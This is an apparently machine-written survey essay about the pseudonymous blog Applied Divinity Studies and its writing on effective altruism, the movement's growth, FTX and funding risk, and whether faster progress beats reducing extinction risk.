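# Applied Divinity Studies: essays on progress, effective altruism and AI

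## The blog and the two movements it writes about

Applied Divinity Studies is a pseudonymous blog of essays on technology, science, philosophy and philanthropy. Its author began it around 2020, during the pandemic lockdowns, and writes for three overlapping groups. The first is effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find and act on the ways of doing the most good. The second is progress studies, a movement to understand what causes scientific, technological and economic progress and how to speed it up. The third is the rationalists, an online community centred on the forum LessWrong and interested in clear reasoning and the dangers of advanced AI.

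Most of what the author has disclosed about the blog comes from The Browser's *Browser Interviews*, a long conversation over instant messenger, apparently in 2021. The blog's name comes from an existential crisis that lasted several years and may be ongoing. The first posts were about mechanism design, the study of rules and incentives that steer self-interested people towards a chosen result. Later posts covered the culture of the technology industry, and then how scientific institutions organise themselves. By the time of the interview, many of the essays were about effective altruism. Most readers came through other people's newsletters and Twitter feeds, whose owners the author had cold-emailed.

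Because the blog is pseudonymous, most of the author's friends have little idea what the author does from day to day, and the author cannot mention the blog at a dinner party. As a result, the opinions of acquaintances have stopped mattering to the author. The author claims only a limited freedom, since emails and public comments about the blog still have an influence, and describes the gain as being able to choose whose approval to want. The pseudonym also leaves readers with no degree or employer to go by, so they have to judge each essay on the evidence it presents.

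The essays appear on the blog's site, and the author has posted copies of several on LessWrong and on the EA Forum, the main discussion board for effective altruism. Some of the writing seems to have been paywalled, because the author, under the handle AppliedDivinityStudies, once asked whether EA Forum members were allowed to link to their own paid work, and mentioned paid newsletters on Substack. The same account later commented on an interview that the investor Peter Thiel gave to the *New York Times* in June 2025 and linked to a longer write-up, so the author was still writing in mid-2025 or later. It is unclear whether new essays have followed in 2026.

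### Effective altruism and its funders

Clara Collier, who edits the magazine *Asterisk*, and Jason Crawford, a leading writer in the progress movement, compared that movement with effective altruism (EA) in an exchange of letters, *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It's a Constructive Dialogue!*. Crawford describes the history of EA as a chain of reasoning. The philosopher Peter Singer concluded that a true altruist would give most of what they had to the desperately poor. Others used spreadsheets to work out which charities saved the most lives per dollar. Philosophers then extended the concern to people not yet born, and preventing human extinction became the most important cause.

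Collier disputes the order of events, saying these strands existed side by side from about 2007 to 2009. At Oxford, William MacAskill and Toby Ord were setting up Giving What We Can, which was then devoted to global poverty. Meanwhile, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld were building GiveWell, and Eliezer Yudkowsky was debating the economist Robin Hanson about whether superintelligent AI would wipe out humanity. The groups have worked together a great deal but have never fully merged. This matters for any claim about the movement's size, because donations to malaria charities can rise while recruitment to AI safety stalls, or the reverse.

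GiveWell researches and recommends cost-effective charities, mostly in global health. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, is the largest grantmaker aligned with EA. Most of the money it directs comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy began inside GiveWell, and the two did not formally separate until 2017, as the author notes in *Why Hasn’t Effective Altruism Grown Since 2015?*

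*Alexander Berger On Philanthrophic Opportunities And Normal Awesome Altruism* (December 2021) is Applied Divinity's interview with the co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy who was responsible for its work on global health and wellbeing. Berger said that saving a child's life through the best available charities cost about $5,000, and that the first vaccination programmes for poor countries had saved lives for several times less in the 1990s. He expected good opportunities to keep getting scarcer because the world was improving faster than invested money grew, which he saw as a reason for donors to spend within their lifetimes.

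### Longtermism and existential risk

Open Philanthropy's other half followed longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's future prospects. Berger described to the author, in words, a simple multiplication that connects the two ideas. For example, suppose that a trillion people could live in the future and a project lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million. The expected gain is a million lives. At $5,000 a life, a donor to global health would have to spend $5 billion to save as many.

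Asked about volcanic eruptions and other disasters that would probably leave survivors, Berger said that work on such risks is much harder to measure than bed nets and lacks the enormous stakes of preventing extinction. Open Philanthropy therefore often found it less compelling than either, although it did fund some work on catastrophes from which civilisation might fail to recover.

The small probability is the weak point of the multiplication. AppliedDivinityStudies observed in an EA Forum comment that people have good base rates for some unlikely events, but not for the chance that one person's year of work on AI safety will prevent a catastrophe. Such an estimate might multiply five quantities, each uncertain by a factor of ten. In the worst case, the product is uncertain by a factor of 100,000, which is enough to turn the best use of money into a poor one. The comment explains why a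 person might feel uneasy about acting on such an estimate, but it does not reject longtermism on this ground.

### Progress studies

The economist Tyler Cowen and Patrick Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, proposed the name "progress studies" in 2019. Crawford sees several routes into the movement. Some people think the progress of the last few centuries is the best thing that ever happened to humanity and want to know how to keep it going. Others want to defend reason, science and free markets. Still others believe that technological and economic progress has slowed over roughly the last fifty years and want to find out why.

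The two movements have much in common, including a taste for long blog posts. Collier and Crawford think they disagree mainly about how far to trust a model. EA supporters are more willing to accept a calculated result that goes against intuition, and will put a probability on almost anything. People in the progress movement tend to reply that some things are too uncertain to quantify. Crawford adds that EA treats progress as close to unstoppable, whereas his own side considers it fragile and in need of defence. Collier concedes that spreadsheets leave things out, but she values building them. She does not accept that the risks of AI are unknowable, since forecasts about the next few decades rest on observations of technology that already exists. The movements' methods probably differ less than their slogans suggest. Crawford justifies progress by its effects on human life, and Open Philanthropy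 has made grants for innovation policy and for the study of how science works.

### The author's position

The author belongs to EA more plainly than to progress studies, and has criticised both. In 2022 Vaintrob, Moorhouse and Monrad, all from EA organisations, launched the EA Criticism and Red Teaming Contest for critical writing about the movement ("red teaming" means looking for the strongest case against a plan). In *Announcing a contest* (2022), they offered $100,000 in prizes and asked judges to reward work that had changed their minds about something important. The judges included staff of Open Philanthropy and the Centre for Effective Altruism, and "Applied Divinity Studies, independent blogger". The prize money came from a programme of the FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed later that year.

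In comments to prospective entrants, AppliedDivinityStudies offered to reward even a tweet thread if it was good enough, but said that substantive mistakes would count against an entry if public information could have prevented them. The author also mentioned personally donating to "neartermist" causes, which help people and animals alive now. Elsewhere on the forum, the author argued that it is healthy for the community to doubt Open Philanthropy's reasoning and look for its errors, but that it does more harm to suspect its intentions and assume that it makes grants for political or publicity reasons. This distinction is sensible for ordinary disputes about grants, though it offers little help when the intentions really are bad.

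The author has been friendly towards progress studies but sceptical of it. The author told The Browser that there was not yet a science of progress, only a subculture from which one might grow. In December of the year before the interview, the author published a somewhat harsh critique of several people in the movement, including the policy researcher Caleb Watney. Watney shared it with his followers, and the two stayed in touch. The author adopted Cowen's sense of which questions deserve attention but disagreed with many of his answers.

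One line from the interview sums up the author's outlook: "Be as weird as possible without destroying the world." The first half rests on an argument about risk. Economists often assume that a person's wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income, so that going from $50,000 to $100,000 helps about as much as going from $100,000 to $200,000. Someone who cares only about their own comfort should therefore play safe. For the world, however, each person is one holding in an enormous portfolio. If an experiment in music, cooking or business fails, the person who tried it bears most of the loss, but if it succeeds, others everywhere can copy it. The author concludes that altruists should take many more risks than they do, provided that markets and trade spread the good novelties and let the bad ones die out. The second half of the motto excludes experiments whose failure would ruin everybody, because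 the argument does not hold for them.

### Breadth, depth and checking

The blog covers so many subjects that readers may wonder why they should trust it on each one. The author raised this question early, in "Beware the Casual Polymath" (2020), which warns against trusting people for the breadth of their interests when they lack depth. Someone who knows one field well can catch a generalist's mistakes in that field but almost nowhere else, so each additional subject makes the generalist look cleverer and their claims harder to check.

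The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog took the other side in "In Defense of the Casual Polymath". Generalists may be useful because they carry ideas between fields and notice questions that specialists overlook, but this does not make a wide range of interests evidence of being right. The warning is about trust, so answering it requires a reason to think generalists are reliable in each subject.

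On the EA Forum, AppliedDivinityStudies advised people to find ideas by reading widely, including dogmatic and unreasonable writers, and to make something coherent out of what they read. The author also urged EA to bring in outside specialists, such as development economists to evaluate GiveWell, and to commission professional historians, since reading a couple of secondary sources is no substitute for the discipline. When The Browser asked for reading in the author's areas of expertise, the author doubted having any. The author tried to be bold about ideas but careful about facts, because a weak post does little harm if people ignore it, while false statistics or missing details would destroy a reputation. Before publishing a piece on the economist Ashish Arora's research, the author sent him the draft and asked whether it misread his work. On LessWrong, AppliedDivinityStudies explained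 that the blog had few posts about AI risk because the author had nothing particularly smart to say.

A dispute about crime in San Francisco illustrates the method. A post on the EA Forum had cited the city as a place where lighter sentencing led to more crime, based on a *Wall Street Journal* article by Michael Shellenberger. He wrote, without giving a source, that District Attorney Chesa Boudin's office had charged 62% of theft cases in 2019 and 46% in 2021. AppliedDivinityStudies was fairly confident that the numbers came from the *San Francisco Chronicle*, which had actually compared 2018–2019 with 2020–2021, a period that included the first year of the pandemic. The author then checked the district attorney's yearly figures. The share of cases charged fell in 2020 but rose above its 2019 level in 2021, both for theft and for crime overall.

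The author then argued that there was no good evidence of a rise in crime either. Reported shoplifting fell between 2019 and 2020. Shellenberger had blamed theft for the closure of Walgreens drugstores in San Francisco, but the chain had already announced in 2019 that it planned to close 200 stores, and its closures in the city in 2021 were not far above the historical average of 3.7 a year.

The first half of this check is much stronger than the second. The office's yearly figures directly contradict the claim that it charged a smaller share of thefts in 2021 than in 2019. The fall in shoplifting has the same defect that the author found in Shellenberger's numbers, since shops were closed and streets were empty in 2020, and police figures leave out thefts that shopkeepers don't report. The author's conclusion on this point was suitably modest. Lighter punishment might raise crime, or prison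 might raise it by cutting people off from lawful work. Common sense could support either view, and nobody is entitled to pick the one they prefer without better evidence.

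## Whether effective altruism stopped growing, and what FTX showed about its money

In "Why Hasn't Effective Altruism Grown Since 2015?" (March 2021), the author was puzzled that several measures of the movement's size had hardly risen since 2015 or 2016, when Open Philanthropy started to pay for recruitment to effective altruism. Money moved (the donations that reach charities because GiveWell recommended them) jumped between 2014 and 2015 and then roughly levelled off. Grants from Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures both peaked in 2017. Google searches for "effective altruism" climbed from 2013, peaked in 2017 and fell back to about their 2015 level. Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, kept gaining members, but its annual growth rate peaked in 2015.

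Much of the argument that followed depended on the difference between a level, a cumulative total and a growth rate. If a society recruits 1,000 people every year and nobody leaves, its level of recruitment is flat, but its membership, which is a cumulative total, rises from 1,000 to 2,000 to 3,000. The growth rate of that membership falls from 100% in the second year to 50% in the third. Google searches and yearly grants are levels, whereas Giving What We Can's membership is a cumulative total. The author recognised that a total can rise while interest stays flat, but still took the falling growth rate as a sign of stagnation.

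The author found fault with most of the obvious explanations. EA's heavy moral demands and detached, numerical language might put people off, but they would have done so before 2015 as well. LessWrong declined in 2015 and 2016, and some people blamed Slate Star Codex, a blog by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, for drawing its readers away, but searches for Slate Star Codex had not grown since 2015 either. Perhaps the movement would have shrunk without the money spent on recruitment, though the author had no way to check this. Or perhaps funding had levelled off and everything else had followed.

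The author then offered a more speculative answer, that people are either disposed to effective altruism or not. On this view, the movement grows quickly while such people are discovering it and stops once they have all heard of it, however much anyone spends on outreach. The disposition need not be innate, since a formative experience might produce it. The evidence was mostly personal. Peter Singer's argument that we should help distant strangers as we would rescue a drowning child had seemed obvious to the author at first reading. The author's friends would agree with every step of the case for EA and still not take it up, although the author could usually get them to join clubs and attend events.

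### Replies and concessions

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, objected that the author had counted one fact twice. From 2015, a large part of GiveWell's money moved came from Open Philanthropy, and that part stayed about the same size for several years. The two plateaus were therefore largely the same plateau, and it reflected the decisions of one couple, Moskovitz and Tuna, more than the number of people in the movement. Explaining the stagnation by a slowdown in funding was also nearly circular, because the stagnation was mostly that slowdown. Giving What We Can's membership had grown about sevenfold since 2015. Grace thought that the evidence mildly favoured growth, and that people should hold off explaining a stagnation until someone had shown that it existed.

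A commenter on LessWrong looked only at GiveWell money from outside Open Philanthropy. The right-hand column below projects the 2011 to 2013 growth rate, about 46% a year, into later years.

| Year | Money moved outside Open Philanthropy | If the 2011–13 trend had continued |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | $4.1 million | $4.1 million |
| 2013 | $8.7 million | $8.7 million |
| 2015 | $43.4 million | $18.5 million |
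| 2017 | $45.7 million | $39.2 million |
| 2019 | $83.3 million | $83.1 million |

The 2019 figure is almost exactly on the early trend. In 2015, donors gave more than twice what the trend would predict, and almost any series looks flat for a while if it starts from an exceptional year. The trend is weak because it rests on only two early data points, and a few large gifts could have moved any of these numbers. Still, these donations nearly doubled between 2015 and 2019, so they had not stopped growing.

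Peter Hurford, of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, had already collected about thirty measures in *Is EA Growing?* (2018). By Grace's count, only two of them had peaked in or before 2015. Page views and newsletter sign-ups at 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, were rising, but views of EA's Wikipedia page and the number of people who identified with the movement in its own survey were not. Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours warned that some of these measures mattered 10 or 100 times more than others, and ranked Open Philanthropy's grants first. Grants are a reasonable measure of how much good the movement is doing, but a poor measure of how many people are in it.

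Hurford also made the strongest objection to the idea of saturation. In Rethink Priorities' surveys, more than 95% of American university students had never heard of effective altruism. People suited to the movement are probably more likely than most to come across it, but saturation would require nearly all of them to be among the fewer than 5% who had heard of it. New students also arrive every year, so a saturated movement would settle at a steady rate of recruitment instead of running out of recruits.

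Other replies suggested that the movement had slowed partly by choice. Alexander recalled that, around 2014, Good Ventures began giving so much that ordinary donors felt less necessary. Giving What We Can had recorded $222 million in donations in its whole history, and Good Ventures gave roughly that much every year. "Earning to give", or taking a well-paid job in order to donate, lost much of its appeal, and the movement began looking for talented people to do the work directly, though those jobs were hard to get. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute added that EA leaders had discussed the dangers of rapid growth in 2014 and 2015, and that several groups later gave up mass marketing to look for fewer, more committed people.

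Good Ventures was also deliberately holding money back while GiveWell and Open Philanthropy built up the staff to spend it well. The author had doubted that a shortage of good projects could explain the plateau, because a donor can always buy more bed nets. Someone who had worked at both GiveWell and Open Philanthropy replied that the organisations disliked providing more than half of any charity's budget, and Bensinger added that they hoped to find something better than bed nets.

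In a follow-up later that week, the author accepted most of this, agreeing that the movement was stagnating in some ways and growing in others, largely as planned, and that donations to GiveWell's charities from outside Open Philanthropy were well up. The author's revised question was why spending on growth did not show up in some of the measures. The author still maintained, against Grace, that even a 50% chance of stagnation was worth trying to explain. The author also disliked the idea that a mature movement must be hard to enter, arguing that if newcomers face a daunting amount of earlier work, the community has failed to summarise it for them, and that people can still get in faster by bringing in a neglected discipline such as macroeconomics.

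The follow-up also printed letters from readers about how they had come to the movement. Many had recognised ideas they already held. One organiser had spoken to more than 800 people and could name only one who had since taken the Giving What We Can pledge. By contrast, a mathematics student denied having had such ideas all along, and a Christian who had resisted EA friends for about a year changed their mind after reading a blog post by another Christian. The letter writers are not a random sample, but their accounts do suggest that a person can be unmoved by one case for EA and receptive to another, which makes it hard to tell who lacks the disposition.

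### Growth since 2021

GiveWell's next figures soon made the essay out of date. Its donors gave over $240 million to recommended charities in 2020, 60% more than in 2019, according to *GiveWell money moved in 2020*. Funds raised, a slightly different measure that GiveWell adopted the following year, rose from $293 million in 2020 to $595 million in 2021. Avar, a commenter on the EA Forum, thought this growth was evidence against the essay, which had reasonably used money as a key measure of growth.

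The increase should be broken down in the same way that Grace broke down the plateau. GiveWell reported that Open Philanthropy supplied $304 million, or 51%, of the 2021 total. Gifts from other donors still rose quickly, by 57%. The number of identified donors giving through GiveWell more than doubled, from 19,268 in 2018 to 41,862 in 2021. Not every GiveWell donor is an effective altruist, but this growth is hard to reconcile with the idea that everyone suited to effective altruism had already heard its message by 2015.

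Since then, trends in money and people have diverged. The last two columns of this table cover donations made through GiveWell and exclude Open Philanthropy's grants to charities.

| Year | Total funds raised | Identified donors | Share of money from donors of $1 million or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $293 million | 36,724 | 41% |
| 2021 | $595 million | 41,862 | 52% |
| 2022 | $603 million | 36,020 | 56% |
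| 2023 | $355 million | 31,910 | 55% |
| 2024 | $415 million | 30,777 | 59% |
| 2025 | $616 million | 35,098 | 73% |

GiveWell (2023) described 2022 as its best year yet, although the total raised had risen by only 1%. In 2023 the total fell steeply, to $100 million from Open Philanthropy and $255 million from everyone else (*GiveWell fundraising up 17% in 2024, driven overwhelmingly by returning donors*). GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* gives a new record of $616 million, including $516 million from individual donors. Of this, $360 million came from 39 people or families. There were still 16% fewer identified donors than in 2021. Returning donors gave 77% more than the year before, which could happen if a fixed group of committed people became richer or more generous. Rising donations are therefore weak evidence against the author's theory about dispositions.

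Counts of people are a better test of whether effective altruism stopped growing. The Centre for Effective Altruism runs conferences, courses and student groups. *CEA is growing again* (Li, McCurdy and colleagues, 2026) reported that participation grew by 20–25% in 2025, after two years of moderate decline. The centre had aimed for 7.5–10%. About 58,000 people took at least one active step to explore EA through its programmes, up from 47,000, and attendance at its main conferences rose by 28% with no change in the admission standard. If outreach can beat its target by this much, there are still suitable people to reach. The growth was uneven, though. Much of the 58,000 count consists of people who looked at three or more pages of a website, and the number of people logging in to the EA Forum rose by only 1%.

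Funding estimates also depend on which organisations are counted. *Historical EA funding data* (2025) first reported a steady fall in grants after 2022, but its author withdrew that finding after readers supplied figures for more funders. Moore (2026), in *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*, covered a wider set of more than 70 organisations and estimated that the money they moved rose from about $1.2 billion in 2024 to $2 billion in 2025. Donors rose from roughly 69,000 to 86,000, though some people were counted more than once. Around 80% of the money went through GiveWell and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy).

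### How much to stake

A movement with so few large donors is exposed to whatever those donors have invested in. Before November 2022, almost all of EA's expected money belonged to Moskovitz, who held Facebook stock, or to Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. *Is EA over-invested in Crypto?*, a forum post, asked whether the movement should stake half its wealth on an even chance of tripling the stake or losing it. The author replied with the Kelly criterion, a formula for what share of one's wealth to stake on a favourable bet for the fastest growth over many bets.

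If *p* is the chance of winning and *b* is the profit on each dollar staked, the share to stake is

*f* = *p* − (1 − *p*) / *b*

For a bet with an even chance of tripling the stake, the profit on a win is two dollars per dollar staked, so *f* is 0.5 − 0.5/2, or 25%. For a bet with a 75% chance of doubling the stake, *f* is 0.75 − 0.25/1, or 50%. Both bets return $1.50 on average for each dollar staked, but the second justifies twice the stake because it loses half as often. When the chance of losing everything staked is even, *f* approaches 50% as *b* grows but never reaches it.

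The triple-or-nothing bet also shows what goes wrong with a larger stake. Someone who stakes half their wealth either doubles or halves it. One win and one loss cancel out, so they can expect no growth in the long run, even though each bet increases their wealth by 25% on average. Someone who stakes a quarter ends up with either 1.5 or 0.75 times their wealth, so one win and one loss leave them 12.5% better off.

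However, the formula maximises the logarithm of wealth, the usual assumption about personal wellbeing, under which an extra dollar is worth a tenth as much to someone ten times richer. When a donor buys bed nets, the millionth net does nearly as much good as the first, so the donor can reasonably accept more risk. The author later cited an Open Philanthropy chart on which cost-effectiveness roughly halves when spending rises tenfold, though Open Philanthropy warned against taking the chart literally. If the value of an extra dollar falls that slowly, the best single stake on the triple-or-nothing bet is about 75% of wealth, three times the Kelly figure.

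In 2020 the author had gone further and argued that returns to wealth are perfectly linear for a utilitarian who gives it all away. Bankman-Fried described his own attitude to money as roughly linear. Someone whose returns were strictly linear would stake everything on any favourable bet. After ten all-or-nothing bets at these odds, average wealth would be about 58 times larger, but the chance of having nothing left would be 1,023 in 1,024.

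The author added practical qualifications. Donors have to consider their whole portfolio, including whether cryptocurrency and Facebook stock tend to fall together, and they should count the money that future supporters will bring. More importantly, EA did not own or control Bankman-Fried's wealth, so it could not sell part of his stake. It could still have invested other money elsewhere, or planned its spending around the possibility that his money would never arrive.

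### What the author wished to have said about FTX

FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. Bankman-Fried had misused customers' deposits, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. The author's "What I wish I had said about FTX" seems to date from late 2024, since it looks back over about two years. The author criticized the movement for not asking how likely FTX was to collapse for any reason, which required no inside knowledge, but did not blame it for failing to detect the fraud.

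The author began with base rates, or how often similar companies fail. The author listed seven startups that had gone badly wrong, including WeWork and Theranos, out of perhaps 145 that had been worth more than $10 billion, and counted four failures among about 40 large cryptocurrency exchanges and funds. The author admitted that these rates, about 5% and 10%, are rough. The first list mixes bankrupt companies with survivors that lost most of their value, although either outcome would hurt a charity relying on the shares. The second includes the lender BlockFi, which went bankrupt after FTX did and largely because of it, so some of this evidence wasn't available beforehand. Even without BlockFi, the risk would be far too large to ignore.

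The next argument used FTX's valuation. Some people had speculated that Bankman-Fried might become the first trillionaire, which would require FTX to be worth about $2 trillion. Investors valued it at $32 billion, or 1.6% of that. If a company's price is roughly its potential value multiplied by the chance of achieving it, that valuation implied a chance of about 1.6%, or about 4% after allowing for a ten-year wait at a 10% discount rate. This is a good reply to anyone who was counting on a trillion dollars, but it isn't an estimate of the chance of collapse, because a company can fall far short of $2 trillion and still be worth a great deal.

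A commenter pointed out two further reasons for caution. People do not always keep their charitable pledges, and if a single giant donor breaks one, there are no other donors to make up for it. The price of Bankman-Fried's shares at the time already included investors' hopes for the company's growth.

The author had three reasons for thinking this risk mattered even to people who care only about the total good they do. A charity that receives $10 million one year and nothing the next has to lay off its staff, and cannot easily rehire them if the money returns. Extra money also does less good once the best opportunities are funded, and this decline is probably faster in work on existential risk than in global health. Finally, EA had become well known in 2022, and its reputation affected who would work for it or donate to it.

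Some readers remembered people making such points before the collapse. AppliedDivinityStudies recalled only passing remarks, such as that the money was "not liquid yet", and thought that a movement that might receive anywhere from nothing to $1 trillion should have studied the range carefully. The amount affects what to fund today, because a richer movement should accept weaker projects. GiveWell now makes this kind of decision openly. In *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026), GiveWell said it expected to make about $1 billion in grants that year and had lowered its minimum cost-effectiveness from eight times its benchmark to six, partly because it expected more money. It also plans to start each year with enough funds to cover that year's grants, which protects charities if a donor suddenly loses their fortune.

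Effective altruism's dependence on a few fortunes has eased only a little. Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025, and its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) puts the part from donors other than Good Ventures at just over $200 million. Moore sees a possible "third wave" of donations from people made rich by AI companies, but considers it very uncertain whether and when the money will come. The questions Applied Divinity Studies raised about FTX apply to these fortunes too.

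### Fraud, blame and deference

One commenter objected that the essay had missed the point, because people cared that FTX stole and would not have cared much if it had merely failed. Another answered that charities and individuals had made major decisions expecting the money, so an honest bankruptcy would have hurt them as well. Each is right about a different harm, since better financial planning would have protected grantees but not the customers who lost their deposits.

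Commenters on *Wrong lessons from the FTX catastrophe* also disagreed about whether outsiders could have foreseen trouble. One argued that an unregulated offshore exchange with a hedge fund on the side was an obvious danger. Another replied that people in finance and cryptocurrency had generally regarded FTX as serious and secure.

A third critic took up the essay's comparison between leaving EA over FTX and losing faith in God after learning that a priest was bad. The critic asked readers to imagine that a tenth of all priests preyed on children. Honest priests would then have a duty to change their church, the critic argued, and EA likewise had to make sure that the next billionaire it created was not another Bankman-Fried. The author agreed that the priests should be extremely worried, but distinguished this from blaming themselves for not having known. The author also preferred to say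 that the movement had "embraced" billionaires rather than "created" them, and expected much more vigilance next time. The author thus concedes that EA needs reform but proposes none. Base rates of business failure would not help a movement spot a dishonest donor or limit that donor's influence.

The analogy rests on the author's view that EA never asked for deference. The author would have understood why a leader's disgrace might shake people's commitment if someone had said in 2018 that EA meant supporting whatever Moskovitz chose to fund, or believing whatever the philosopher Nick Bostrom had thought hardest about. But the author saw EA as a movement that reasons from first principles, examines evidence and explains its decisions openly, and compared it to Protestantism, in which believers can read scripture for themselves. None of the people the author had met who said they had "left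 EA" had taken up another form of altruism. The author argued that children still needed bed nets and animals were still in cages, so the losses of money and talent made each remaining person's contribution more valuable.

This is a persuasive account of what should justify a donation, but a less persuasive description of how the movement works. About 95% of the money GiveWell raised in 2025 came from donors who let GiveWell decide where it should go. They could check its published reasoning, but few people have the time or training, and most are trusting GiveWell's judgment after all.

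## Whether faster progress is good

Donors who have decided how much to stake must still choose between preventing extinction, which longtermists usually prefer, and speeding up progress. *The Moral Foundations of Progress* (2021), a review of Tyler Cowen's book *Stubborn Attachments*, compares these aims. Cowen called the 34-page review excellent and excerpted it in a post of the same name (2021) on Marginal Revolution, the blog he co-writes.

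### The case for growth

In an essay for the online magazine Cato Unbound, Cowen argues that a society should hold firmly to only two things, sustainable economic growth and absolute human rights. He doubts that people will ever agree on how to rank everything they value. According to *Stubborn Attachments*, the Foresight Institute's notes on his argument, the closest he comes to common ground is the view that a rich society such as the United States is better than a poorer one such as Albania. If growth brings more of almost everything people value, they can pursue it together without agreeing on a ranking.

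According to an AI-generated abstract in an online bibliography, the author tested this argument by noting that economic growth has historically gone together with gains in wellbeing, happiness and opportunity, then asking whether endless growth would remain compatible with so many different values. The doubt is reasonable, because a correlation that held at past levels of wealth and technology may not hold at much higher ones. It has already failed for some animals, since factory farming spread as countries grew richer. The Foresight Institute notes list animals as a known problem for Cowen's argument because their interests and ours are not aligned in any simple way.

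Another premise concerns existential risk, since a society might have to choose between growing quickly and lasting a long time. According to the abstract, the author also wanted the movement to defend its basic assumptions, define its main terms precisely enough to measure them, enforce standards of reasoning and find practical ways to speed up progress.

Little work of this kind existed. An applicant to ACX Grants, a programme run by Scott Alexander, proposed to study whether humanity could slow technology down if it wanted to, and which kinds of technology make extinction more likely. In the application, which is reprinted on a wiki page called *Progress Studies*, the applicant named only the author's essay and one of their own as notable earlier efforts. The author had agreed to mentor the applicant, so this judgment was not independent.

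### How long civilisation will last

The passage that Cowen printed is about how much weight to give future wellbeing. Cowen rejects giving it less weight merely because it comes later. The author accepted this premise and drew a conclusion from it that Cowen does not. If humanity were equally likely to die out within 100 years, within 1,000 years, or only after a million years or more, nearly all the expected value would lie in the longest future. The author added that this would hold even if the middle case had a 99% chance and the longest only 1%.

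On this view, growth matters because it brings forward the "saturation" point, after which growth can add little. The author cited Nick Bostrom's paper "Astronomical Waste", which estimated that the loss from arriving late is tiny compared with the loss from extinction.

Whether faster progress or lower extinction risk gains more depends on how long civilisation lasts, as a simplified example (not the author's own) shows. If every year after saturation is worth the same and civilisation ends on a fixed date, reaching saturation 100 years sooner gains at most 100 years' worth of value. Under the same assumptions, cutting the risk of early extinction by one percentage point gains 1% of civilisation's whole length.

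| Civilisation lasts | Gain from progress 100 years sooner | Gain from one percentage point less extinction risk |
|---|---|---|
| 700 years | at most 100 years' worth | 7 years' worth |
| 10,000 years | at most 100 years' worth | 100 years' worth |
| 1,000,000 years | at most 100 years' worth | 10,000 years' worth |

The options break even at 10,000 years. The fixed end date matters because if faster progress also brought the end forward by a century, it would gain nothing.

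On the same assumptions, the two options are nearly equal in value in the author's 99% example. The expected length of civilisation is 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000, or 10,990 years, so cutting extinction risk by one percentage point is worth about 110 years, slightly more than the century of progress. The far future does hold most of the expected value, as the author said, but the choice also depends on how much each project can achieve. A project that cut the risk by a tenth of a percentage point would be worth about a ninth as much as the century of progress.

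Cowen expects a much shorter future. In a talk at Stanford, he guessed that advanced civilisation had another 600 or 700 years, which would leave too little value ahead to justify always playing safe. Ben Eisenpress quoted the talk in a comment on Max Daniel's *Progress studies vs. longtermist EA* (2021), an EA Forum post. Eisenpress saw no way, other than expecting a short future, to give future people equal weight and still put anything above preventing extinction. Another commenter, Peter Hartree, quoted a later interview in which Cowen said 700 or 800 years and called the figure "semi-joking but also semi-serious".

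At 700 years, the century of progress is worth up to 14 times as much as the one-percentage-point cut in extinction risk. But Cowen would have to be very sure of his guess, because even a 1% chance of a million-year future instead would make preventing extinction worth more in this example. Cowen also replies that such small chances should not decide everything. He compares this kind of reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a slight chance of eternal reward is reason enough to believe in God, and wants an ethics that works for humans here on Earth.

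Jason Crawford defends progress without assuming a short future. He hopes civilisation will last for millions or billions of years, but he cares more about people who exist than about people who might exist, and says he is not an altruist. In *Help me find the crux between EA/XR and Progress Studies* ("XR" is existential risk), he asked whether any sacrifice would be too great for a reduction in existential risk, such as ending poverty a century later than necessary. By the calculation above, a century's delay is negligible in a million-year future. Readers who find this intolerable have a reason to question the calculation's moral assumptions, even if its arithmetic is right.

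Crawford also objected that the growth rate matters, not a fixed number of years gained. Daniel agreed for a short future. Over 500 years, 3% annual growth produces about 21 doublings and 2% only 14, so the economy ends up roughly 100 times larger at the higher rate. The constant-value example therefore understates the case for growth if civilisation is short-lived. Daniel expected physical limits to constrain growth over longer periods. He quoted an estimate that, if demand for power kept growing at its current rate, humanity would use as much as the Sun generates in 1,350 years and as much as all the stars in the Milky Way combined in 2,450 years. Crawford did not trust predictions that far ahead, and suggested that future value might come from better arrangements of matter instead of more matter. Daniel thought this unlikely to remove the limits, because anything of value probably requires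 information processing, which takes energy.

### Whether growth makes the world safer

Many people in the progress movement think that growth makes the world safer. Hartree suggested that Cowen, like Peter Thiel, sees political danger in stagnation. When an economy stops growing, one group can gain only at another's expense, which may make conflict more likely. Thiel told an early effective altruism conference that continued stagnation in the rich world was a one-way path to apocalypse, whereas innovation offered at least a chance of survival. Cowen does agree that the world should spend more on reducing existential risk. Daniel counts permanent stagnation as an existential risk in itself.

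In Crawford's version of the argument, knowledge, technology, infrastructure and general wealth help people survive many kinds of disaster, so faster progress may be the best way to reduce the danger.

Whether faster progress helps depends on where the danger comes from. Suppose humanity must live through a period when the risk of extinction is 0.1% a year. If the period lasts 200 years, the total risk is about 18%. If faster progress shortens it to 100 years, the total falls to about 10%. But if each new invention brings its own danger, however quickly it arrives, faster progress does not lower the total risk and leaves people less time to build safeguards.

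The physicist David Deutsch has argued that nearly every civilisation that perished could have saved itself with a little more knowledge, such as better farming or weapons. The author replied under Daniel's post that this may be true of warring societies but not of global catastrophes. The author argued that no ancient society could have put off the Bronze Age without being dominated by more aggressive neighbours, but that humanity today could cooperate to hold back a dangerous technology, though it would be difficult.

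Cowen sent the author comments, which the author paraphrased in the same discussion. Cowen acknowledged that the far future matters in expected-value calculations, but thought that this favoured practical work on institutions over agonising about philosophy. He also mentioned the risk of falling behind less cautious developers of AI. The author took this risk as a reason to work quickly on safe AI and hard on international cooperation, and suspected that Cowen might count both as progress anyway.

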